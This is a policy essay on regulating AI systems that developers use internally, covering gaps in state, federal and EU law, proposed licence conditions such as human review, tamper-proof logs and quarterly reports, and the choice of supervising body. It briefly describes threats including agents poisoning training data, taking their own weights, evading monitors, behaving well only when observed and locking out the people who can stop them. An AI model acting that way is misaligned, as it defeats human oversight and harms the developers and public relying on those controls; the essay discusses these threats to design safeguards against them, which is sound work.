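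Internal versions of a model can also be more dangerous than public ones. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that developers often keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Internal agents may also be able to read the company's code, write new code and launch training runs, which a customer's chatbot can't do. Delaney and colleagues group the possible harms into sabotage of AI research, misuse by employees, and theft of the weights by a person or by the model itself. An agent that poisoned the next model's training data would do its damage long before release, and testing the finished model might not reveal the poisoning.

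A model's release has a clear date on which legal duties can begin, but internal use often doesn't, because a model can pass gradually from an experiment to something the company relies on. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it might be far more capable, although the company judged each change too small to report. A condition on the company, such as requiring a named person's approval before any AI agent changes training code, avoids this problem because it applies from the first day of training, whether or not the company ever sells the model.

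Rules that take effect at release also give companies a reason not to release their models. Delaney and colleagues expect developers to become more reluctant to sell models that speed up AI research, because doing so would help their competitors. The strongest models might then spend longer in internal use, where the fewest rules apply.

### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development as of August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had used its own models to make the ratings.

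On 6 September, OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene.

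Writing code is also only part of research. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are limited evidence, but they fit OpenAI's admission that people still set its research priorities.

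The companies' figures are hard to compare even with their own earlier ones. Kwon and Casper cite Dario Amodei as saying in 2025 that AI generated about 90 per cent of Anthropic's internal code. That is higher than the threshold Anthropic reported for May 2026, when Claude was presumably doing more, so the two figures probably count different code.

No law in force requires an outsider to check any of these numbers. The outside evidence that exists, such as METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, comes from companies that chose to cooperate. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) also mentions a METR assessment for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. That assessment was the first to compare the risks of internal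 use across companies.

### What each law reaches

| Measure | What covers an unreleased model | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety framework must address internal use, with a confidential risk summary every three months | No definition of "extensive" use and no outside check |
| New York RAISE Act | The same, plus a disclosure statement before a large developer develops or operates a frontier model in the state | The statement identifies the company, not its internal models |
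| EU AI Act | Possibly most duties, if internal use counts as putting a system into service | Lawyers disagree, and detailed model reports are due only at market release |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Framework, quarterly risk summaries, registration, and outside assessment of the largest developers | Public report only on release |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill | Duty to hand over code, data and weights on request | Its ban applies only to release |

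SB 53 requires a large developer to review its risk assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it "extensively" inside the company. Kwon and Casper point out that the statute does not define "extensively," which could refer to how long the company uses the model, how often, or how much it depends on the results. The developer must also send quarterly summaries of its risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services. These contain the company's conclusions but not the underlying test data, and the office has no independent way to verify them. A developer with too little revenue to count as large would not have to send any summaries, however heavily it relied on its own models.

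The FRONTIER Act text published by the U.S. House of Representatives improves on California's law in two small ways. It leaves out the word "extensively", so developers would have to explain in their frameworks how they decide whether to use a model internally at all. California lets a developer choose another "reasonable" schedule for its summaries, but the bill would require the Under Secretary to agree to it. Very large developers would also need an outside assessment of the risks from internal use, and the Commerce Secretary could restrict that use in an emergency.

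But the bill's specific penalties for false statements by developers cover release reports, registration statements and the reports that the largest developers file after an outside assessment. They don't mention the quarterly summaries, so a company that misled the Under Secretary in one would probably face only the general federal law against lying to the government. The clause overriding state law mostly refers to developing, training, evaluating and releasing models, so a state might still be free to regulate a model that a company used only to trade shares. State rules on AI research would be less likely to survive, because such research is a form of development. After the Hugging Face breach, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models to the bill (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

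Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the Department of Energy could demand code and weights from any covered developer, but it would first have to know that the developer had a covered model. If the company released nothing, the department would have no sign that the model existed.

### The dispute over the EU AI Act

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) calls it an open question whether the Act covers internal deployment. The case for coverage starts with Article 2, which applies the Act to companies that put AI systems into service. Article 3 defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system for the company's "own use". A coding agent that a developer builds for its engineers seems to fit that definition.

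It is harder to show that the Act's most demanding duties cover internal use, because those duties apply to general-purpose models, which Article 2 mentions only when a company places them on the market. Supporters of coverage rely on Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, which treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system that it puts into service. Recitals help courts interpret EU law but don't create duties by themselves, so a developer could argue that the article's wording should prevail.

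A developer could also invoke two exceptions. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems made solely for scientific research, and Article 2(8) excludes research and testing before a product reaches the market or goes into service. Kwon and Casper argue that using AI to speed up the development of a commercial product isn't purely scientific research, which seems the better reading. An American company might also argue that the Act doesn't apply to agents it runs in California. Pistillo notes that the Act could still apply, because it also covers systems whose output people use in the EU.

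The dispute matters less than it appears, at least for companies that have signed the EU's code of practice, because they must assess risks throughout a model's life and report serious incidents even if they never release the model. However, the detailed report on a model is due only when the model reaches the market. That report must describe how the company used the model to develop other models, so the AI Office would learn of such use after it had happened.

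### The main proposals

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by the research organisation Apollo Research, drew attention to internal deployment as a possible legal loophole and described internal systems as the ones AI researchers outside the companies understand least. That report and Acharya and Delaney's *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* (IAPS, 2025) both proposed regular reporting and outside evaluation or oversight.

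Later papers address what to report. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking how researchers spend their time, how often AI systems subvert controls, and how much of the research budget goes to capital, such as computing, rather than staff. Charnock and colleagues list questions about capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. One of their four priority questions is what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how. Delaney and colleagues organise their reports around means, motive and opportunity.

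Kwon and Casper compare two ways to decide which systems a law should cover. The law could cover systems based on what they do, such as whether they have access to sensitive infrastructure, but the regulator would depend on the company's description. Or it could cover systems that take more than a set amount of computing to run, which is easier to check but a worse guide to risk. A law could also combine the two by requiring companies to declare systems based on what they do and letting the regulator use computing records to check whether anything was left out.

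### Drafting the duties

Five conditions could turn these proposals into part of a licence:

1. The developer keeps an inventory of every model it uses for AI research, engineering, evaluation or security, and updates it within five working days of a change.
2. A named senior manager approves in writing, for at most 90 days, any AI agent's power to change training code, training data, evaluations or security systems.
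3. A qualified person who did not direct the agent reviews and signs each such change before it takes effect, except minor changes of a kind the approval lists.
4. The developer logs those agents' actions in a record that no agent can edit, and keeps it for five years.
5. The developer sends the regulator a report every 90 days, using definitions the regulator has set, and a short notice within ten days of any major change.

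The inventory covers released models too. Charnock and colleagues define an internally deployed model by its tasks, because a model sold to the public can also write training code or generate training data. The company could list trivial variants together, but any version with weaker safeguards or new permissions would need its own entry. An inspector could check the inventory against records from the software that assigns jobs to chips. If those records showed 40 million chip-hours of running models for staff and agents, and the listed models accounted for 37 million, the company would have to explain the other 3 million.

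Written approval would cover an agent's powers, so a manager would not have to approve every line of code. The approval would name the model, the systems it could change and the person who could switch it off. Charnock and colleagues suggest asking companies which uses they prohibit, such as letting a model modify its own weights. A licence could make a few of those prohibitions compulsory, starting with a ban on agents changing the systems that monitor them.

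Human sign-off looks like the weakest of the five conditions, because a tired reviewer can approve anything. The company could test its reviewers by planting known faults in the code they check. If they caught 41 of 50, the company would know that roughly a fifth of such faults were getting through. Airport security managers test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. An AI reviewer could add another check, but it might share the blind spots of the agent that wrote the code.

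Logs make the other conditions enforceable. An inspector could pick 100 changes at random and ask for each one's approval, the reviewer's name and the time spent on the review. The logs would have to be stored on a system the agents can't control.

The notice in the reporting condition is necessary because a developer could start using a model internally and announce it between two quarterly reports. Mythos Preview went from first internal use to announcement in 42 days.

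### A sample quarterly report

Suppose a developer with 40 reviewers sends the regulator these invented figures for two successive quarters.

| Measure | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Models in the inventory | 6 | 9 |
| Research "led" by AI, on the company's own scale | 20% | 22% |
| Changes by agents to training code | 8,000 | 14,000 |
| Changes a person reviewed first | 7,600 | 9,800 |
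| Changes classed as minor, with no review | 400 | 4,200 |
| Average review time | 18 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Serious faults found after merging | 12 | 9 |
| Average time to find them | 6 days | 21 days |
| Agent actions that monitors blocked | 30 | 4 |
| Share of research spending on computing | 70% | 78% |

The share of research led by AI, probably the figure a newspaper would quote, hardly moved. The review figures are much more worrying. Reviewers spent

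7,600 × 18 minutes = 2,280 hours

on the code in the second quarter and

9,800 × 7 minutes ≈ 1,143 hours

in the third, so the time they spent halved while the number of changes rose by three quarters. The company may not have broken any condition, because a person signed everything outside the minor category. But that category grew from 5 to 30 per cent of all changes. The regulator should ask what the company reclassified as minor, and who approved it.

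The fall in serious faults from 12 to 9 may not be an improvement. If a fault takes three weeks to find, as the next row suggests, the company has probably not yet found many of those it merged in September. The rise in spending on computing is also ambiguous, since it could come from replacing researchers with agents or from higher chip prices.

Agents did far more work, but monitors blocked far less of it. The agents may have behaved better, or they may have learned to avoid the monitors, as METR feared after testing GPT-5.6 Sol. The company may also have loosened the monitor's settings. To check for looser settings, an inspector could run the second quarter's monitor over the third quarter's logs and count how many actions it would have blocked.

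A regulator could publish in advance the changes that would lead it to question a company. It might question any company whose share of unreviewed work rose by more than five points, whose review time fell by a third, or whose agents did more but had fewer actions blocked. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a level at which such measures would trigger limits. It also notes that limits are hard to set because faults found later are lagging indicators. Rough thresholds are easier to accept for questions than for limits, because a mistaken question takes a few days of staff time, while a mistaken limit could stop the company's research.

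The regulator's options after a bad answer are less clear. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order an extra outside assessment, but only of the largest developers. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. A licence could provide one such way by letting the regulator cancel an agent's approval and return its work to people, a much milder step than stopping the company.

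### Trade secrets

Companies have reasonable objections to publishing some of these figures. Charnock and colleagues accept that data on computing use could reveal a new training run long before release, and that describing how a company uses its agents could give competitors ideas. They also worry that rivals would speed up if they saw a jump in a company's internal computing. They would limit public reports to summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted third parties. Kwon and Casper point out that drug companies already submit detailed trial plans to the FDA before and during testing.

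Details of the safeguards need even more protection, because a dishonest employee could use them. Delaney and colleagues would put everything about insider threats in a confidential annex. The FRONTIER Act expressly exempts outside assessors' reports from public-records requests, but not the quarterly summaries, for which it only requires the Under Secretary to restrict access. The general exemption for confidential business information would probably protect the summaries, but a sentence in the bill expressly exempting them would remove the doubt.

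### Measures a company can bend

Each company currently chooses its own measures, so it can choose flattering ones. Fixed definitions help, but they don't solve the problem. Suppose a company reviews 700 of its 1,000 changes, or 70 per cent. If it splits every reviewed change into three, it can report that it reviewed

2,100 ÷ 2,400 = 87.5 per cent

without any extra review. An inspector who drew a random sample and measured the amount of code in it would notice. The regulator should also require raw counts as well as percentages, and make a company that changes its method recalculate the previous year's figures.

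Charnock and colleagues think that companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because their reports leave a written record. That seems optimistic for a company whose licence might depend on the figures it reports. They also cite METR's concern that the pressure to publish could discourage companies from examining their own practices closely. The regulator should therefore penalise false or missing reports and treat a bad figure only as a reason to investigate.

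### Slower defensive work

Attackers can use a newly discovered flaw within hours, so waiting for a reviewer could leave a company exposed. This objection has some weight because agents are good at finding such flaws, which is why Anthropic first released Mythos Preview to a small group of cybersecurity partners. A licence could let an agent take protective steps immediately, such as disconnecting a machine or cancelling a password, if a person reviewed them within 24 hours. Anything that loosened security would still need prior approval. The exception would have to exclude the logs, the monitors and the accounts of the people who can stop the agents, or an agent could use it to lock those people out.

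The duties would eventually slow ordinary research as well. With 40 reviewers and 65 working days in a quarter, 14,000 changes come to

14,000 ÷ (40 × 65) ≈ 5.4

per reviewer per day. If the number of changes doubled twice, each reviewer would face about 21 a day, or roughly 22 minutes per change in an eight-hour day with no breaks. The company would then have to hire more reviewers, make fewer changes or ask for a wider exemption. Supporters of slower AI development would count that as a benefit of the rule. Setting up the inventory is a smaller burden, since Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost of reporting to come at the start.

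### Where a model evaluation is still necessary

An inspector could check the inventory, approvals, signatures and logs from records. The planted faults test the reviewers, not the model. The quarterly report consists mostly of counts, except for the share of research that AI leads. Someone would have to judge what counts as leading, but they would look at completed work rather than test scores.

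Records provide only part of the evidence needed under Delaney and colleagues' three headings of opportunity, means and motive. A model's opportunity to cause harm depends largely on its permissions and on how closely the company watches it, and records cover most of that. Its means are its abilities, which require tests. Its motive is harder still to assess. The guide suggests "honeypots", situations that tempt a model to misbehave when it appears to be unobserved, but a model that recognises the trap can behave well there and misbehave elsewhere. SB 53's quarterly summary has to cover the overall risk of internal use, so it needs evidence on all three.

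A company will eventually ask to drop human review for an agent it considers reliable. The regulator could not decide this from records alone, because a long run of clean changes might mean only that reviewers had missed the bad ones. It would need to test the agent's behaviour, which was the least trusted kind of testing in 2026. Until those tests improve, the safest rule is to let the company widen the category of minor changes slowly, one kind of change at a time, and to require a person to sign off on anything that affects training data, monitoring or security.

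## Choosing the body that issues and supervises licences

A licensing law has to name a supervisor to decide when a developer may relax human review of its agents or weaken its safety framework. Congress has roughly four options. It could use an existing agency, create a new one, let the industry run a private regulator under an agency's supervision, or license several private regulators that compete for developers as clients.

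### An existing agency or a new one

Thomas reviewed the existing agencies and found a drawback in each. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has the most experience of supervising private regulators, but it lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is politically controversial. The Department of Energy, which Hawley and Blumenthal chose for their testing programme, has no regulatory culture, and the Commerce Department tends to favour industry.

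He chose Commerce anyway because it already houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He agrees with OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that CAISI has the core expertise to build around. He would separate CAISI's testing of frontier models from its parent body, which develops standards and does not regulate. The FRONTIER Act's new Under Secretary would also work in Commerce, and Trahan's November 2026 provisions include an Office of AI Security. An office inside a department can use the department's lawyers and payroll, while a new agency could take years to set up.

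Commerce would have a conflict of interest, though, because it would supervise developers while also deciding which advanced chips American companies, including Nvidia, the developers' main chip supplier, may sell to China. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the commerce secretary's family influenced his decisions, but the department's conflict would exist whatever they find.

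Pay is a problem for any agency. Thomas argues that Congress could let a regulator hire outside the civil service pay scale and charge the industry for its costs, but that in practice it gives such freedoms only to private bodies. This slightly overstates the case, since the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which charters national banks, has its own pay scale and is funded by fees from the banks it supervises. But its salaries are still far below the $1 million a year that a good AI engineer can earn.

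Politicians and companies disagree about whether to have an agency. In May, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said nobody in the White House wanted a "giant new bureaucracy" to approve AI (The Star, *No new bureaucracy to police AI products in the US, Hassett says* (2026)). Amodei wants a federal agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block releases from its first day (Axios, *Behind the Curtain* (2026)). Rivalry between committees in the new Congress may also influence the choice, since different committees would oversee a regulator under the SEC and one in the Commerce Department. Some incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their jurisdiction.

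### How FINRA works

The third option is a self-regulatory organisation (SRO). The usual American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a nonprofit that polices securities brokers. It oversees more than 3,200 firms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd*, and most brokers who deal with the public must join.

FINRA writes rules, but the SEC generally has to approve them before they take effect, and it can add to, delete or cancel them. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, gives the example of Rule 3110, which requires each firm to set up a system for supervising compliance with securities law. If a firm has no such system, FINRA can bring a case and fine, suspend or expel the firm. The firm can appeal inside FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court. Expulsion usually ends a brokerage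 business, so membership works much like a licence.

### The AI versions of 2026

Thomas first proposed an SRO for AI in April. On 25 June Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) took up the idea under the name "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his own version, which he calls a Standards Body, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*.

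| | FINRA | Thomas | Google | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board | 12 public governors, 10 from industry | Independent governors outnumber industry's by two or three | Independent directors and industry representatives, numbers open | Includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives |
| Who pays | Member firms | Sellers of computing, who pass on the cost | Industry | Mostly industry |
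| Who can rewrite the rules | SEC | Supervising agency, within set subjects | Agency has a veto | Not stated |
| Who can shut a company out | FINRA, subject to SEC review | Agency suspends released models, SRO imposes lighter penalties | Not stated | A failed test would keep a model off the market |

Google proposes starting with annual audits of whether each company follows its own safety framework. Each company could respond to the findings before the auditor finished the report, which would go confidentially to the FARO. Google's president of global affairs describes the audits as "voluntary" (Walker, 2026, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*). A body that could not compel audits would be poorly suited to supervising licences.

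Hassabis would have developers voluntarily share models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them to enter the American market. His proposed body would only have "encouraged" developers to vet key staff and maintain strong cybersecurity. A licence should require those practices first, because an inspector can check them now, while companies and regulators still dispute the tests.

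The government's plan is the least documented. On 20 July, Claims Journal (2026) carried a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator reporting to the SEC. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* describes a draft order for an AI self-regulatory organisation that circulated inside the administration but did not advance.

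An executive order could not have created the full version because, Thomas argues, only Congress can make membership compulsory and the rules binding. In the meantime, he suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, exempt from antitrust law, and make government contracts depend on following its standards.

Hassabis had hoped for a working body "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). By early December the administration had only the voluntary accord and a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by former SEC chairman Jay Clayton. The force's recommendations are due around 1 February 2027, 120 days after 4 October. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Clayton has pointed to the risk-management models of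 the SEC and the Federal Reserve, so the SRO idea may return.

### Competing private regulators

The fourth option replaces the single SRO with a market of private regulators. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), which predates Ball's paper with Ramakrishnan, proposes a government commission to license them. A developer could choose one, meet its standards and undergo a yearly audit. In return, people harmed by a user's misuse of the developer's models could not sue the developer for damages unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The regulator could withdraw this protection from a developer that broke its standards.

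Companies would be tempted to pick the most lenient regulator. To discourage this, Ball would let the commission cancel a negligent regulator's licence, which would immediately end protection for every developer it had certified. A careful company would therefore have a reason to avoid a regulator with careless clients. The federal version would need a different way of appointing commissioners. Ball would let Congress appoint some of them, but the Supreme Court held in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that people Congress appoints can't exercise this kind of executive power.

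In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht objects that a company convinced it was about to change the world would have little fear of lawsuits and could opt out. He also worries that government would lose expertise while private regulators did the daily work, and that developers would claim their secrets were too sensitive to show a private body. The first objection seems decisive against using this scheme for licensing, because a licence has to bind companies that would rather not take part.

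Hadfield's "regulatory markets" would require every developer to stay in good standing with a licensed private regulator or face penalties. The government would judge the regulators by outcomes it had set. One of her examples is that a model should not make it easier for a non-state group to build a biological weapon than existing methods already do. She expects competition to draw money and talent into inventing better ways to test and control AI.

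Outcomes work well for self-driving cars, which have enough accidents to count. Catastrophes are too rare. Suppose a lax regulator's clients had a 2 per cent chance each year of causing one, and a strict regulator's clients had 0.5 per cent. The chance that the lax regulator would get through five years with a clean record is

0.98^5 ≈ 0.90,

against about 0.975 for the strict one. The government could tell them apart only by examining their methods or testing the models itself. With five to ten frontier developers in the country, three competing regulators would also have only two or three clients each, and losing one could close them.

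### Industry capture

A frontier AI body would start with a handful of members, so each could have more power over it than any one of FINRA's 3,200 firms has over FINRA. Some of its prospective members are already shaping its remit. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* argues that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem.

Thomas has the most detailed answers. The agency would decide which companies must join, so members could not set the criteria to suit themselves, whereas Google would let the FARO itself write the eventual membership test. Under Thomas's proposal, members would elect the industry governors, so no company would be guaranteed a seat. A charge on computing, within limits set by statute, would fund the body. This would make it less dependent on any one developer, but by less than it might seem, because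 Google sells computing as well as building models and would still be one of the largest payers.

Thomas's rule for choosing independent governors is a bigger weakness, because a candidate would need separate majorities of the industry governors and the independent ones. On a board of seven independent governors and five from industry, three industry governors could block anyone they thought too strict. Thomas reasonably wants governors whom the industry respects, but the statute should let the independent governors fill a seat alone after the industry governors have refused two candidates.

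Members have some reason to want enforcement, since each would like inspectors to look hard at its rivals. Government agencies can be captured too, and Hadfield thinks private regulators are probably no more prone to capture, because one that takes bribes can lose its licence and all its business. The history of finance does not strongly support either side. Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, had been on the board of FINRA's predecessor, which examined his brokerage without uncovering the fraud. The SEC also missed it, despite receiving six substantive complaints.

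### Public power in private hands

American courts let private bodies help regulate only if a government agency keeps the final say. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the law that empowered a new private regulator for horse racing, because the FTC could approve or reject the regulator's rules but not change them. Within weeks, Congress gave the FTC the power to change them. An AI statute that relies on a private regulator should therefore let the agency change that regulator's rules from the start. Thomas would limit these changes to certain subjects and require the agency to give reasons that a court could review.

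Expulsion raises the same problem. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the appeals court in Washington concluded that FINRA probably could not use a fast-track process to expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case on its merits. The ruling was preliminary and did not stop the disciplinary case. It suggests that a private body could investigate an AI developer and recommend withdrawing its licence, but the withdrawal should wait for an agency's decision. A statutory deadline for the agency's review could keep the delay short.

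The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, objects more broadly that FINRA enforces federal law without any properly appointed officers. Leaving final decisions to agency officials would address part of this objection, but the foundation also objects to private staff conducting examinations. If courts agreed, an SRO could do little more than write standards.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that these constitutional fixes defeat the purpose of using a private regulator. In 1934 Congress left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC soon afterwards, wanted government to stay in reserve and "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". In 1975, after gaps in self-regulation had become clear, Congress gave the SEC much more power over the private bodies' rules and penalties. Cato expects a private AI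 regulator to follow the same path, accumulating approvals, appeals and delays until it is effectively a federal agency.

The history is accurate, but it is a weaker objection to a licensing body than to a club that sets technical standards. Cato concedes that some of the federal control was justified, and it would leave suspensions and exclusions to government. Withdrawing a licence is among the most coercive steps a regulator can take, so federal control over that step is an advantage.

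Cato would split the rest among several small private bodies, such as one for cyber risks under the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and one for biological risks under the health department. This could work for tests, which differ by subject. It would work much less well for conditions on the company, because both bodies would inspect the same list of people who can copy the weights.

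### A president who can dismiss the regulator

Independent agencies used to have some protection from the White House, because the president could remove their leaders only for good cause. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC, without good cause. Thomas writes that since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the leaders of independent agencies at will, and concludes that formal independence is no longer a reason to prefer one agency over another.

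He considers this the best argument for an SRO. Its governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only their own board could remove them. They would be more insulated than FINRA's governors, whom the SEC can remove for wilful violations. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, also prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls.

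The protection is only partial, because the president would control the agency that approves the SRO's rules and budget and can veto its new governors. Private boards can also yield to pressure without a legal order, as Nvidia's did when it reinstated Jensen Huang. And the more firmly a statute shields the SRO's board from the president, the more open it is to the objection that unaccountable people are exercising public power.

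A president might also want the regulator to do nothing. A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) could keep inspecting while its supervisor was idle, but under Thomas's design the serious penalties would stop. State attorneys general don't answer to the president, which is a good reason for a federal licensing law to leave state laws in force.

### How the choice affects testing

The proposals differ in how many of their conditions require model tests, though judging a condition takes the same evidence whether an agency or a private body does it. Hassabis's proposal depends on tests most, since benchmark results would determine both which developers count as frontier developers and which models reach the market. Thomas would start from training compute and audit a company's practices from data selection onwards, but would also require every model, including those only for internal use, to pass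 safety evaluations. Google's proposal would depend on tests least at first, though Google would move to testing models once the FARO has adopted standards. Ball would cover the company as a whole but let each private regulator choose its own mix of audits and evaluations.

The licence conditions should influence the choice of body more than the reverse. Supporters of a self-regulatory organisation stress its expertise and its ability to pay salaries that a civil service can't match. But comparing access lists with logs doesn't require an engineer paid $1 million, so an agency could afford the staff to supervise a licence whose conditions can mostly be checked against records. A private expert body could write and run the tests that determine when a developer's security requirements increase, with the agency approving its methods. If a court later struck down that body's powers, the developer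 would still have to vet staff, keep logs and report incidents.

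## Inspecting a licensed developer

### From filings to follow-up

The licensing supervisor's inspectors would begin off-site by looking for inconsistencies in what the developer has already filed, such as its safety framework, quarterly reports, incident reports and latest audit. If the quarterly report lists nine models in use and the security filing lists six, they would ask about that difference first.

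Document requests come next. The inspectors should choose the sample themselves, because a company that picks its own examples will pick good ones. Suppose one in 20 of the changes that AI agents made to training code skipped the human review that the licence requires. The chance that a random sample of 59 changes includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 95 per cent.

If only one change in 100 had skipped review, the inspectors would need a sample of 299 for the same chance.

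Interviews show whether the records describe what people actually do. An inspector might ask a manager how she approves an agent's powers, then ask three engineers separately how they get that approval. If the engineers describe a form that nobody reads, her signature is weak evidence that she reviewed anything. Staff will talk freely only if they feel safe. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. A licence should let inspectors question staff without a manager or company lawyer present, and prohibit the developer from punishing anyone for answering.

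Some checks require a site visit, where inspectors can examine the doors and machines and ask to see who is currently logged in to the systems that hold the model weights. These visits work best unannounced.

After an inspection, each finding needs a deadline and a follow-up check that the developer fixed the problem. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Examiners had found many of the bank's weaknesses but had not made it fix them. A licence should therefore limit how long a serious finding can stay open before the supervisor considers suspending the licence.

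### Resident inspectors and bank examiners

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission usually stations at least two resident inspectors at each American nuclear plant. They have offices on site and can stay for up to seven years, a limit meant to stop them growing too close to the operator. The operator must give them immediate access to the plant, and its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. Residents read the overnight logs, watch repairs and visit the control room, while visiting specialists inspect areas such as security. The commission grades its findings by their importance to safety, from green (lowest) through white and yellow to red (highest), and inspects more where the findings are worse.

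A resident inspector can notice that a pump passes every test only because engineers keep repairing it, or that a shift is understaffed. At an AI developer, a resident inspector could see problems that a test of the finished model would not reveal, such as monitoring alerts going unread over a weekend or a manager dismissing the safety team's objections to a release.

American bank examiners judge the whole firm. They rate a bank from 1 (best) to 5 on each of six subjects: capital, the quality of its loans and other assets, management, earnings, access to cash, and exposure to market changes. The overall rating is a judgement, not an average, so a profitable bank can get a poor rating because its managers don't understand its risks. Teams of examiners monitor the largest banks all year round.

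A supervisor could rate an AI developer in the same way on security, control of internal AI, incident response and management. A company could easily dispute a rating of "3 for management" in court, so the supervisor should use ratings to decide how often inspectors return, and act against a licence only when the developer has broken a specific licence condition.

AI evaluators have been moving towards assessing companies as well as models. METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) describes plans to assess the risk of losing control of AI for each company "as an entity". Apollo Research, another evaluator, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model,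 for example on whether its monitors cover every internal use.

### Audits required by law

In Illinois, audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first counts as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier AI safety and must check the company's compliance with the Act and its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer must give the auditor unredacted versions of the documents it publishes, as Wilson Sonsini explains. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the law sets detailed requirements for conflicts of interest and for publishing the audit report.

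The law also requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards. Accountants have long had such standards, but nobody has yet written a full set for frontier AI safety, so the first auditors will largely have to devise their own. They must decide whether the developer has "substantially complied", which leaves them a good deal of discretion.

The FRONTIER Act would add licensed verifiers for the largest developers. They could see unredacted records at any time, which makes them more like resident inspectors than annual auditors. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office. Verifiers could subcontract specialised work but would remain fully responsible for it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every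 year on their independence from the industry. Anthropic's October draft bill has a similar 72-hour duty, according to Baker Botts, but its evaluators would only have to register, not obtain a licence.

California took a different route when Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 in September 2026. SB 813 began in 2025 as a plan for the state to recognise private bodies that would certify developers who volunteered. AB 1405 began as a plan for a public register of AI auditors, with rules on their conduct. Neither bill originally required frontier developers to be audited, but those versions could help create the auditors needed to carry out other laws.

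### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

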